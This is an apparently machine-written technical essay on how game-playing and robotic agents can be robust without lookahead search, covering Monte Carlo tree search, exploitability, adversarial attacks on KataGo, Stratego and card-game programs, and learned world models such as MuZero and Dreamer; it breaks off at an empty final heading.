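# Robustness without lookahead search: learned models, predictive control, ensembles and abstention

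## What lookahead search does and where it cannot be run

In lookahead search, an artificial agent works through many possible futures step by step and picks the action whose futures turn out best. This accounts for much of the strength of chess and Go programs. It also contributes to robustness, meaning acceptable performance under unfamiliar conditions or against an opponent looking for weaknesses, because searching a few steps ahead can show that a move that looks good leads to disaster. Many agents, such as household robots, web assistants and driverless cars, often have to act without a reliable way to test the action first, and in those cases their robustness has to come from other methods.

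### A robot crossing a room

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. For example, a wheeled robot might have to cross a living room to reach its charging dock. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the robot's position and speed, where the furniture stands, and whether the dog is asleep. An *action* is a command available to the robot, such as steering along one of ten headings. The *transition dynamics* are the rule by which the current state and action determine the next state or, if chance is involved, the probability of each possible next state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes them as p(x′ | x, u), the probability of state x′ after action u in state x.

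The robot rarely knows the full state and must rely on observations, such as a camera image, which can mislead. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of an image of a door, which could match many places in a building, each calling for a different action. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose an action from its observations. A trained network turns an image into a heading in one pass, which is quick but involves no checking.

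To compare policies one needs a score. Let the robot earn a reward of 1 for reaching the dock, −1 for falling down the stairs and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. The effective horizon is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, so a robot that makes ten decisions a second effectively plans about two seconds ahead with γ = 0.95 and about ten seconds ahead with γ = 0.99. The *value function* gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a particular policy. A spot one metre from the dock has a high value and the head of the stairs probably has a low one, even though the robot has not yet received any reward at either place.

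### How tree search corrects a policy

The plainest search tries every action, then every action after that, and so on. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the strongest Go programs, spends its effort more selectively. It builds a tree of possible futures by repeating four steps:

1. Starting from the present state, the program follows the tree it has built so far, taking at each state the action with the highest score.
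2. When it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, it adds that state.
3. It estimates the value of the new state, either by playing on to the end or, in newer programs, with a neural network trained for the purpose.
4. It carries the estimate back along the path and updates the average value and the visit count of each action on the way.

When the allotted visits run out, the agent typically takes the action that the search visited most. The score in the first step is what makes the search selective. One common version, which Murphy gives, is

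Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where Q is the average value found so far for action a in state s, P is the probability the policy gives that action, N(s) and N(s,a) count visits to the state and to the action, and c sets how much exploring the search does. The first term favours actions that have gone well. The second favours actions that the policy recommends and the search has seldom tried.

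A small calculation shows how this overrules a bad policy. Suppose a loose cable lies across the straight path, but the robot's policy gives probability 0.8 to driving straight ahead and 0.2 to a detour round the table. Simulated runs are worth 0.2 straight ahead and 0.7 by the detour, c = 1, and an untried action counts as 0. The first six visits go straight ahead, following the policy. The second term for the untried detour keeps growing, and the seventh visit goes there. The detour gets 85 of the first 100 visits, so the robot takes it. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, call tree search a "powerful policy improvement operator" because its choices are usually much stronger than those of the network that guides it. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, used the improved choices as training targets for the network, so the next search started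 from a better policy.

The correction works only if the search visits the better action. If the policy's probability for the detour is lowered from 0.2 to 0.02 and the rest goes to the straight path, the search does not try the detour until it has visited the straight path 185 times. A search that stops at 100 visits therefore repeats the policy's mistake. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) points out that AlphaZero, the successor program that also plays chess, can fail to improve its policy when the search leaves some of the immediately available actions unvisited. The paper proposes sampling the candidate actions without replacement, so that visits are not concentrated on the same few actions.

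### No accurate simulator

Every visit in the tree depends on working out which state follows the agent's action. In Go, the rules determine this exactly. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) observed in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that the best-known planning programs all rely on such rules or on an accurate simulator, which prevents their direct use in robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants. Nobody has written such rules for a robot in a living room, where they would have to cover how its wheels grip a curling rug and what the dog does when it wakes.

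### Too many branches, or too much hidden information

Exhaustive search may be infeasible even with a perfect simulator. With ten headings at each step, there are a million possible sequences over six steps and a trillion over twelve. A computer that tests a million sequences a second finishes the six-step search in one second and the twelve-step search in eleven and a half days. Random outcomes increase the number of paths further. Murphy gives the computation required for exhaustive forward search as (number of states × number of actions) raised to the power of the depth. If each heading could lead to only three different outcomes, twelve steps would already give about 5 × 10¹⁷ paths. Sampling a few next states for each action reduces the base but not the exponent. Tree search ignores most branches, which works well where the policy and the value estimates are good at identifying the branches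 that matter.

Hidden information creates a different difficulty. In Texas hold'em poker, an opponent's two cards can be any of 1,326 pairs, few enough for a program to reason about all of them. In Stratego, a board game in which each player sets out 40 pieces with their ranks concealed, there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. The right move also depends on what the player would do under other arrangements. For example, whether a bluff works depends on how often the player would have made the same move with a strong piece, so the program has to consider situations that it knows are not the actual one.

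Stratego programs can now use lookahead search, which for some years looked out of reach. DeepNash, introduced in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reached the level of human experts without search, because its designers had judged the search space intractable for every existing technique. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that does search. A second network, trained on the program's own games, generates likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces. Ataraxos plays out candidate moves against a sample of these arrangements, estimates how good each move is, and adjusts its policy for that one decision. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws, and cost a few thousand dollars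 to train.

So what counts as "too many possibilities" for search changes as methods improve. The need for a simulator has changed less. Ataraxos uses one that performs millions of state updates a second, and Sokota and colleagues claim practical promise only for problems where people can build fast, accurate simulators.

Strong play also does not always require search. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a policy for a real-time strategy game with hidden information and an enormous number of possible actions. It was trained using plain self-play, in which the policy learns from games against itself. After seven days on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Those scores measure its strength against people, not against a program trained to find its weaknesses.

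### Actions that cannot be undone or cannot wait

Without a simulator, an agent can sometimes search in the real environment by trying an action, seeing what happens and going back. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* with an agent that uses websites. At each decision the agent tried several clicks or keystrokes, a language model scored the resulting pages, and the agent backtracked from pages that scored poorly. On 910 tasks in working copies of real sites, search raised the success rate of an agent built on the 2024 model GPT-4o from 18.9% to 26.4%. Some of the gain came from tasks in which the agent's first idea was wrong and it could go back and try another.

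To return to an earlier state, the agent reset the website and replayed the actions that led there, which is easy on a copy of the site. On a live shopping site, an agent that places an order to see what happens has made a real purchase. Koh and colleagues propose barring such actions from the search, using a classifier to recognise them or rules for known pages, but then the agent cannot test the actions with the most serious consequences. Irreversibility does not prevent search in a simulator, where a robot can fall downstairs repeatedly without harm, but it stops an agent without a simulator from searching in the real world instead.

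Time also limits where search can be run. The web agent's search could need up to 20 times as many calls to the language model. In training, AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds to run the 1,600 simulations behind each move. That delay is harmless in a board game, because the position doesn't change while the program computes, but a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels eleven metres in that time. If a child steps into the road, the car may have to act on the policy's immediate output, without search.

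### Average and worst case, accident and opponent

"Robust" can mean several things, and different measures of it can rank the same policies differently. Suppose a bold policy gets the robot to the dock in 990 rooms out of 1,000 and sends it down the stairs in the other ten, while a more cautious policy reaches the dock in 950 and stops short in 50. With the rewards given earlier, and leaving out discounting, the bold policy has the better average, 0.98 against 0.95, but the worse worst case, −1 against 0. Which measure to use depends on how bad a fall is. A training procedure that maximises expected return optimises the average, so it accounts for the severity of a fall only if the designer builds that into the reward.

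The source of the trouble matters as well. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it meets in use: the robot learned in flats with wooden doors, and its new owner has glass ones. Search can help here because, as Murphy notes, it works out an action for the state at hand and leans less on how well a policy learned earlier happens to generalise. (It still leans on the simulator, which has to include glass doors.)

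A flaw that shows up once in a thousand ordinary games barely lowers a program's average result, but an opponent who finds it can steer every game towards it. *Exploitability* is how much an opponent trained specifically against a fixed policy can win from it. Average strength is a poor guide to exploitability, since people have beaten even "superhuman" Go programs by exploiting such flaws. The Stratego match was a partial test of exploitability. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, had three weeks and 20 games in which to look for weaknesses, and earned a bonus for each win, but he won only one game. That is good evidence that Ataraxos can resist an expert human, but little evidence of what a program could find by playing millions of games against it.

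### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent that cannot check its action ahead of time needs to estimate how far to trust itself, and the distinction between two kinds of uncertainty is important for this. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment. If the robot's wheels slip on polished wood one time in ten, it cannot learn through practice to predict which time is next. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of data or knowledge. If the robot has never driven on carpet, its predictions about carpet may be wrong, and practice on carpet would correct them.

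A single probability can hide how much evidence is behind it. The robot might estimate a 50% chance of crossing each of two floor surfaces when it has succeeded in 500 of 1,000 attempts on one and has never tried the other. Murphy describes a standard way to track such estimates, the beta distribution, which spreads belief over all the possible success rates. Starting from an even spread, the standard deviation of that belief is 0.29 for the untried surface and 0.016 for the familiar one. The forecast for the next attempt is the same, but the sensible behaviour differs. The robot can weigh a known risk against the benefit on the familiar surface, but has reason to test gently, go round, or ask someone on the untried one.

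### Lookahead over predictions

When nobody can write a simulator, the agent can learn one from data. Such a learned model is often called a *world model*, which *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines as a system that predicts the next state, observation and reward from the present state and action. MuZero, a program by Schrittwieser and colleagues, ran Monte Carlo tree search inside such a model and matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules to plan with.

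Search with a learned model is still lookahead search. The tree, visits and averages work as before, but each branch is now a prediction that can be false. If the model has wrongly learned that cables are flat, the search will consistently recommend the straight path, even after examining it a thousand times. More search does not correct the error and may make the result worse, because a model can rank two policies in the reverse of their true order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this failure as model exploitation.

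An agent without a trustworthy simulator has options besides a better model. It can use model-predictive control, in which it plans a few steps, carries out only the first part, observes the result and plans again, so errors have less time to build up. It can use an ensemble of separately trained models or policies and treat disagreement among them as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Designers can also train a policy to allow for its own uncertainty by preparing for the worst case or staying in familiar situations. Finally, the agent can abstain by stopping, refusing or asking for help, provided that stopping is safe.

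## How much robustness search gives in games

Anyone proposing a substitute for lookahead search needs to know how much robustness search provides. Games give the clearest measurements because their rules are exact, researchers can set the number of search visits, and they can train an adversary against a frozen copy of the program being tested until the adversary finds a weakness.

Training such an opponent gives an estimate of exploitability. For games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, define it in a way that amounts to

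E(π) = u(BR, π) − u*

Here π is the policy under test. The first term is what the opponent earns with a best response, the strategy that does best against π. The second is what the opponent earns at equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching strategy. In small games a computer can find the best response exactly. In Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, researchers have to train an opponent and count its wins. This gives a lower bound, because a better opponent might win more. If equilibrium play would split the games evenly, an attacker that wins 72% of them shows that exploitability is at least 22 percentage points. A failed attack is much weaker evidence about exploitability, because someone may train a better attacker later.

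### Two ways to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo uses a network to guide a tree search. The attackers could run this network on any position but could not see its weights.

The researchers started a new network from random weights and had it play against a frozen KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. It chose moves using a modified tree search with 600 visits per move. Ordinary tree search predicts the opponent's moves as if the opponent played like the searcher. The modified version took KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network, so it looked for positions in which KataGo in particular goes wrong. Training began against an early, weak version of KataGo, because the new network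 would have lost nearly every game to a strong one and learned little. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to later versions, and then to KataGo with more and more search.

The first attack exploited the rule that two passes in a row end a game of Go. The adversary got KataGo's network to pass while behind on points under the computer rules, then passed too and won. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Against KataGo with just eight visits per move, the same adversary won 15% of games, or 88% when it switched to a method that used more compute to simulate KataGo's search exactly. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

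They repeated the training against the version with the passing rule, using 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training, and got a different attack. The new adversary induces KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. Against the original KataGo, without the passing rule, it won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million.

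The last two figures come from 50 games each. The 95% interval around the 72% is about 58% to 84%, so the drop between one million and ten million visits could be due to chance, but the drop from 97.3% could not. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary is bad at Go. Amateurs beat it easily, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals.

### Why search helped and did not suffice

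The consequences of the passing mistake appear after two moves. When a search tries a pass followed by the opponent's pass, it reaches the end of the game and uses the true score under the rules instead of the network's estimate. A handful of visits can be enough to expose the error.

With the ring, the capture is more moves away, and the network misjudges nearly all the positions leading to it. In the games that Wang and colleagues examined, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game and often corrected this only one move before it lost the ring. The search uses the same network to choose which branches to try and to score the positions where they end. Suppose the search gives a move 1,000 visits. If 990 of them end in positions that the network scores at 0.99, and ten reach the capture and return 0, the average is 0.98 and the move still looks like a win.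 More visits help because the search also picks the opponent's replies by score. Once it has found the capture, it sends more visits there and the average falls, ideally while there is still time to save the stones. This fits the finding that KataGo judged decisive positions more accurately when it searched more.

A substitute for search in Go has a lower standard to meet than KataGo's playing strength suggests. Multiplying KataGo's search by about 2,400 reduced the attacker's win rate only from 97.3% to 72%. Wang and colleagues cite a similar result from another group, whose attack on a private copy of AlphaZero won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

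### Three attempts at repair

In response, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with the ring attack under way in December 2022. By May 2023 the adversary could not win one game in 50 against KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, adding about 50% to its training compute. After that, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of a small sample at 100,000 visits.

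Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others more thoroughly. They froze each defended program and trained new adversaries against it.

KataGo was first trained against the attack on hand-made positions. By December 2023 it had a year of this training, and the original adversary no longer worked. A retrained adversary still won 65% of games at 4,096 visits by using a different ring. Researchers started a second adversary from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the ring attack, and it found a new attack. It sets up a position where KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. The next adversary used a larger, oblong ring and beat the May 2024 version of KataGo.

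The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round KataGo trained against the latest adversary, which supplied 18% of its games, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. With a modest amount of search, KataGo learned to beat every adversary it had trained against, losing a few games in a hundred. The final adversary, trained after KataGo's last turn, still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. A new adversary that had taken no part in the earlier rounds won 81% at 512 visits with 5% of the defender's compute. The defence also weakened KataGo's play. The starting network beat the hardened one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

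The last defence changed the network's architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that it learns a local test for whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It was the first Go program of that design to reach professional strength, but it also lost to ring attacks. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. This rules out convolution as the cause and leaves self-play training as a likely one, since a program that plays only itself may seldom have reason to build or attack such rings.

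| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
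| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | ring, final adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | ring, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | ring, fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first row gives 10% rather than Wang and colleagues' 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The 467% is so high because the transformer had trained only briefly and the figure includes all the compute used to train the original adversary. Retraining alone took about 73% of the transformer's training compute.

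How much search adds depends heavily on the attack. Raising the nine-round program's search from 512 to 4,096 visits cut the fresh adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%. The final adversary from the same arms race still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring this as "inference-compute robustness", the rate at which a program's results against an attacker improve as the program searches more. They compare that rate with how fast the program improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. Every defended version improved more slowly against the strongest adversaries than against its fixed-search copy.

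An amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time. Against most of the rings, the defender has to capture the small group inside before losing the ring. Against the fresh adversary's ring, the defender only has to avoid filling the last empty point next to their own stones. The networks learned to stop the particular rings in their training data but not rings in general, even with many examples of games decided by a ring.

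There is some reason for optimism, because finding the attacks in the arms race took 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them. Faster attack methods would therefore allow many more rounds. Wang and colleagues also found that the retrained adversary needed more compute for each point of win rate than the original had. They think it plausible that, with enough training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much compute to be practical. The newest version in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for later ones.

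### A champion that does not search

Go shows what more search does for a program that already searches. The card game Legends of Code and Magic allows a comparison with a program that does not search. That program, ByteRL, is the reigning champion and acts directly on its network's output. Each player has a concealed hand and a shuffled deck, with about 2¹⁰¹ possible hidden arrangements at the start of a battle.

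In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) trained a network to imitate the runner-up in the 2022 competition and added search. The program builds plans for its whole turn, keeping the most promising partial plans as it goes. It tests the finished plans against a sample of hands and decks the opponent might hold, simulates one opposing turn in each case, and has the network score the result. It plays the plan with the best average score. Under the official time limit of 200 milliseconds per move, the network alone won 26.8% of battles against ByteRL, and adding search raised this to 51.35% over 10,000 battles.

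Rubin then froze each program and trained an exploiter against it. The exploiter trained against ByteRL settled at a win rate of 90.1%, while the one trained against a version of the searching program that sampled 16 possible worlds reached 61.9%. The two programs are much closer in ordinary play. With 64 sampled worlds, the searching program beat ByteRL 50.5% of the time when it treated every available card as equally likely to be in the opponent's deck, and 56.6% when it guessed the deck from the runner-up's choices.

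The experiment doesn't show how much of the exploiter's 28-point shortfall is due to search. Nobody attacked the imitating network without its search, and that network differs from ByteRL in design and training. The searching program also knew the opponent's deck list during these attacks, which helps a defender. Search is still the most likely explanation, because the rules engine computes exactly what a combination of cards will do, while a policy has to approximate it, and an exploiter can take advantage of bad approximations.

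Sampling more worlds did not increase robustness. The exploiter won 69.3% of games against a version that sampled 64 worlds, which is more than it won against the version that sampled 16. There was only one training run per defence, so the difference may be noise.

### Self-play without search

Whether other policies that act without search are as easy to exploit as ByteRL depends largely on how they train. The simplest form of self-play tends to cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who learns to beat rock becomes vulnerable to scissors. DeepNash, the first program to play Stratego at expert level, trained with a method that limits this cycling by pulling the policy towards an earlier snapshot of itself and renewing the snapshot at intervals.

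In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) found that this method can fail too. A snapshot left in place too long pulls the policy back to outdated play that a fresh opponent can exploit. This happened in 10 of 40 runs at one common setting, while a running average of past policies with the same average age never failed this way in 40 runs. The snapshot's age rises from zero until it is replaced, so just before replacement it is twice its average age. Across the full range of settings, the two methods failed about equally often. These experiments were much smaller than DeepNash's.

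DeepNash won 42 of 50 games against people on a Stratego website in April 2022. Sokota and colleagues point out that these opponents were far below the top level and did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who played it beat it. Its training would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

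The 2026 Generals.io agent is a much stronger example. The game allows half a second per turn, and the agent's network needs about 32 milliseconds on a laptop. Over two months it won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. Straka and colleagues deployed a running average of the network's parameters instead of its latest version, reasoning that the average keeps behaviour that worked against opponents the latest version no longer plays. From early in training onwards, the average was stronger by 65 Elo points. The agent played 256 games against the person the community regards as its best player ever, who had plenty of opportunity to find a trick and won 67. But Straka and colleagues did not train an opponent against the finished agent, so we don't know how well a program could exploit it.

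League training is meant to make that test part of training. AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, learned within a pool of agents. Some of them, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the others, and the main agents then practised against them. Both Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues suggest that training with such populations could give more robustness than self-play, though it would take more computation, and neither group tried it on Go. The closest test in their work was the nine-round arms race, which stopped old attacks but not new ones. A league might do better because it trains against several exploiters at once and from the beginning, whereas the arms race tried to repair a program that already had the flaw.

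The Generals.io agent reached the top of its ladder without league training. Straka and colleagues also cite a study of small games in which well-tuned self-play was at least as hard to exploit as more elaborate methods. The study is useful evidence because exploitability in such games can be calculated exactly, but its result may not carry over to games in which nobody can calculate a best response.

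### Search that assumes too much about the opponent

In Sokota and colleagues' tests, search raised the rating of Ataraxos, the Stratego program that samples the opponent's hidden pieces, from 2,095 Elo for the network alone to 2,218. That gap corresponds to winning about two games in three, though they caution that Elo fits Stratego imperfectly. Barrage Stratego, a smaller variant of the game, allowed a more direct comparison. Pim Niemeijer, the champion who lost to Ataraxos at the full game, first played 50 games of Barrage against the network alone and lost 26, won 21 and drew 3. Against the version with search he lost 31, won 14 and drew 5, although by then he knew how the program tended to set up its pieces.

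Ataraxos's search works only with a penalty that keeps the adjusted policy close to the network's own. When Sokota and colleagues removed that penalty, the rating fell to 1,733, far below that of the network without search. Ataraxos plays out candidate moves with its own network moving for both sides, so the search had fitted its play to the quirks of an opponent who plays exactly like Ataraxos, unlike real opponents.

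Kubicek and colleagues illustrate the underlying problem with a coin-matching game. Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails, and Player 1 then tries to match. Player 1 earns 1 for matching heads, 2 for matching tails and nothing otherwise. At equilibrium, both players choose heads two-thirds of the time, and Player 1 earns 2/3 on average. Suppose Player 1 searches, assuming that Player 2 follows the equilibrium. Heads and tails then have the same expected value (2/3 × 1 and 1/3 × 2), so the search may recommend heads every time. An opponent who notices this switches to tails, and Player 1 earns nothing. The search's arithmetic is correct, but it treats the opponent's behaviour as fixed when the opponent is free to change it.

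Poker programs have a remedy called safe search. It gives the opponent an imaginary choice between entering the position under study and taking the payoff available against the program's original policy. If the opponent gains nothing by entering, the new solution is no more exploitable than the original policy. The method becomes unmanageable when there are too many hidden possibilities to list, so Kubicek and colleagues propose a version that samples them. In their small test games, where they could compute exploitability exactly, this version substantially improved weak policies and made strong ones only negligibly worse.

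Ataraxos gets a weaker form of protection by making only one limited adjustment per decision, which bounds both the damage and the benefit. Kubicek and colleagues prove a related bound for a search that runs to completion while a penalty of strength η holds it near the original policy:

E(new) ≤ ε + R · √(4ε/η)

Here ε is the original policy's exploitability and R is the largest payoff in the game. With R = 1, η = 1 and ε = 0.01, the new policy's exploitability is at most 0.21. So the search could make a nearly unexploitable policy 21 times as exploitable and still satisfy the bound. The bound holds only if the search covers the whole game. A program that searches from its current position and plays the original policy elsewhere can be more exploitable than the bound allows.

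### Does beating strong people show that a program is hard to exploit?

KataGo is the clearest counterexample. Enthusiasts and professionals had practiced with it and used it to analyze games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness before a trained adversary did. Three weeks of games by one Stratego champion, or even 256 games by the best Generals.io player, is a short test by comparison.

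People find it much easier to exploit a weakness than to discover one. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would beat any human opponent. Others have since used the attack against several Go programs that different teams trained separately.

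Wang and colleagues allow that Go may be unusually fragile. Hidden information may also make programs for Stratego and Generals.io harder to exploit than Go programs, because it rewards unpredictable play and makes it harder to steer a program into one prepared position. But ByteRL won its competition in a game of hidden information and still lost nine games in ten to its exploiter.

Sokota and colleagues describe matches between Ataraxos and both people and existing programs. An attack like the one on KataGo looks feasible, because the code is public and Ataraxos took little compute to train. The main obstacle is the search. Each move takes about 1.26 seconds on one of the processors used for training, so a million practice games against the full program, at the average length of its self-play games, would take about seventy times the compute used to train it. The attack on KataGo suggests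 that an attacker could use less compute by training against the network alone and then adding search gradually.

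## Planning with a learned model of the environment

The Go and Stratego programs could search because programmers had written the rules of the game into a simulator. An agent without a simulator can fit a model to records of what followed its past actions. It can then search in the model before each move, or use the model in advance to train a policy that acts without search. Either way, the agent relies on the model's predictions, which are usually most accurate for behaviour like that in the records. This limits how well the model can expose a policy's mistakes.

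### Fitting a model to recorded transitions

A *transition* is a record of a state, the action the agent took and the state that followed. A household robot that logs its position and its command ten times a second collects 36,000 transitions in an hour. Engineers train a network f to predict the next state s′ from the state s and action a, adjusting its parameters θ to reduce the average squared error over the N recorded transitions:

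L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖f_θ(s, a) − s′‖²

When outcomes are random, a model trained on squared error learns to predict their average, which may never occur. Suppose a command moves the robot 10 centimetres nine times out of ten, and the tenth time its wheels slip and it stays put. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 9 centimetres, which never happens. A model can instead output a probability for each possible next state. Training then minimises −log p_θ(s′ | s, a), which is small when the model assigned a high probability to the state that followed. Zidan and colleagues define world models in this probabilistic form, but many systems, including MuZero, predict a single next state.

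To look several steps ahead, a planner feeds each prediction back into the model as the next input, so errors accumulate. Training can prepare the model for this. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trains a model of a robot arm on the sum of two losses. One measures the error of each one-step prediction made from real video frames. The other measures the error of a prediction two steps ahead, which the model makes from its own first prediction.

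### Pixels, latent states or only values

The most literal model predicts the next camera image. Much of its capacity goes into details that don't affect the task and may be impossible to predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree (an example from Assran and colleagues). Generating images is also slow, and a planner may need thousands of predictions for one decision.

Many newer models therefore predict a *latent state*, a short list of numbers into which an encoder network compresses each image. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use 192 numbers per image in their model, LeWM. The encoder and the predictor train together, which creates a problem called collapse: if the encoder turns every image into the same 192 numbers, the next state is trivial to predict and the error is zero, but the model is useless. LeWM's loss has a second term to prevent this:

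L = ‖ẑ′ − z′‖² + λ · R(Z)

Here ẑ′ is the predicted next latent state, z′ is the encoding of the real next image, and λ sets the weight of the second term. R projects a batch of latent states Z onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any departure from a bell curve. Identical states form a spike instead of a bell curve, so collapse incurs a large penalty. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained LeWM with and without this term on a simulated block-pushing task. A linear formula applied to the latent state explained 95% of the variation in the block's true state when the term was included, and none when it was left out.

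MuZero's model is narrower still, predicting only rewards, values and the policy's choices. Its hidden state doesn't have to match anything in the world. Researchers call a model *value-equivalent* if plans earn the same returns in it as in the real environment, whatever else it leaves out. For a robot that has to cross a living room without falling, such a model could leave out the colour of the rug but would have to include the stairs.

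Rewards and values alone can give a model too little to learn from, though. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 500 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on new levels, scoring them from 0 to 1. MuZero scored 0.50. Also training its model to reconstruct images raised the score to 0.57, and training it to predict features of future observations raised it to 0.63 or 0.64, depending on the method. In one game, the plain model's state stopped representing the player's character within five predicted steps, while the state of the model trained to reconstruct images still represented it. The extra training objectives barely helped when the agents had only ten levels to train on. For unfamiliar tasks with a simulated robot arm, the paper gives the most detail on image reconstruction, which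 brought no clear benefit.

### MuZero searches before each move

Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero from three functions:

- The representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value.

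Training takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first position and feeds the next five recorded actions into the dynamics function. The loss adds up three errors at each step k:

L = Σₖ [ ℓ(r̂ₖ, rₖ) + ℓ(v̂ₖ, Gₖ) + ℓ(p̂ₖ, πₖ) ]

(There is also a small penalty on large parameters.) Symbols with hats are predictions. The target rₖ is the reward the agent received. Gₖ is the return, which is the sum of the rewards from the steps that followed and a search estimate of what came after them. The policy target πₖ is the share of search visits each action received, so the policy learns to imitate the search.

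To choose an action, MuZero encodes the current observation as a hidden state and runs a tree search from it, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. For each new branch, the dynamics function predicts the next hidden state and the prediction function scores it. MuZero then picks an action with probability proportional to the number of times the search visited it.

In Go, MuZero played about as well as AlphaZero, which searches with the true rules, even when both searched for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari games, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the model was less accurate. The policy already played well without search. All these results measure average strength, not exploitability.

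### Dreamer plans during training

The Dreamer family of agents uses its model before the moment of action:

1. Recorded experience trains a model that compresses images into latent states and predicts what follows each action, including the reward.
2. The policy acts inside the model, which produces imagined trajectories.
3. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return that the model predicts.
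4. In the real environment, the agent encodes its observation and the policy outputs an action.

Maes and colleagues point out that an agent trained inside a world model no longer needs the model after training. They list Dreamer 4 (2025) among systems that learn to simulate environments such as Minecraft. A policy trained in simulation can act quickly, but it does not check its choices against predicted outcomes. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) notes that such agents are as brittle in unfamiliar situations as agents that never had a model. Any model error that affected training also becomes part of the policy.

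### How much search adds when the agent acts

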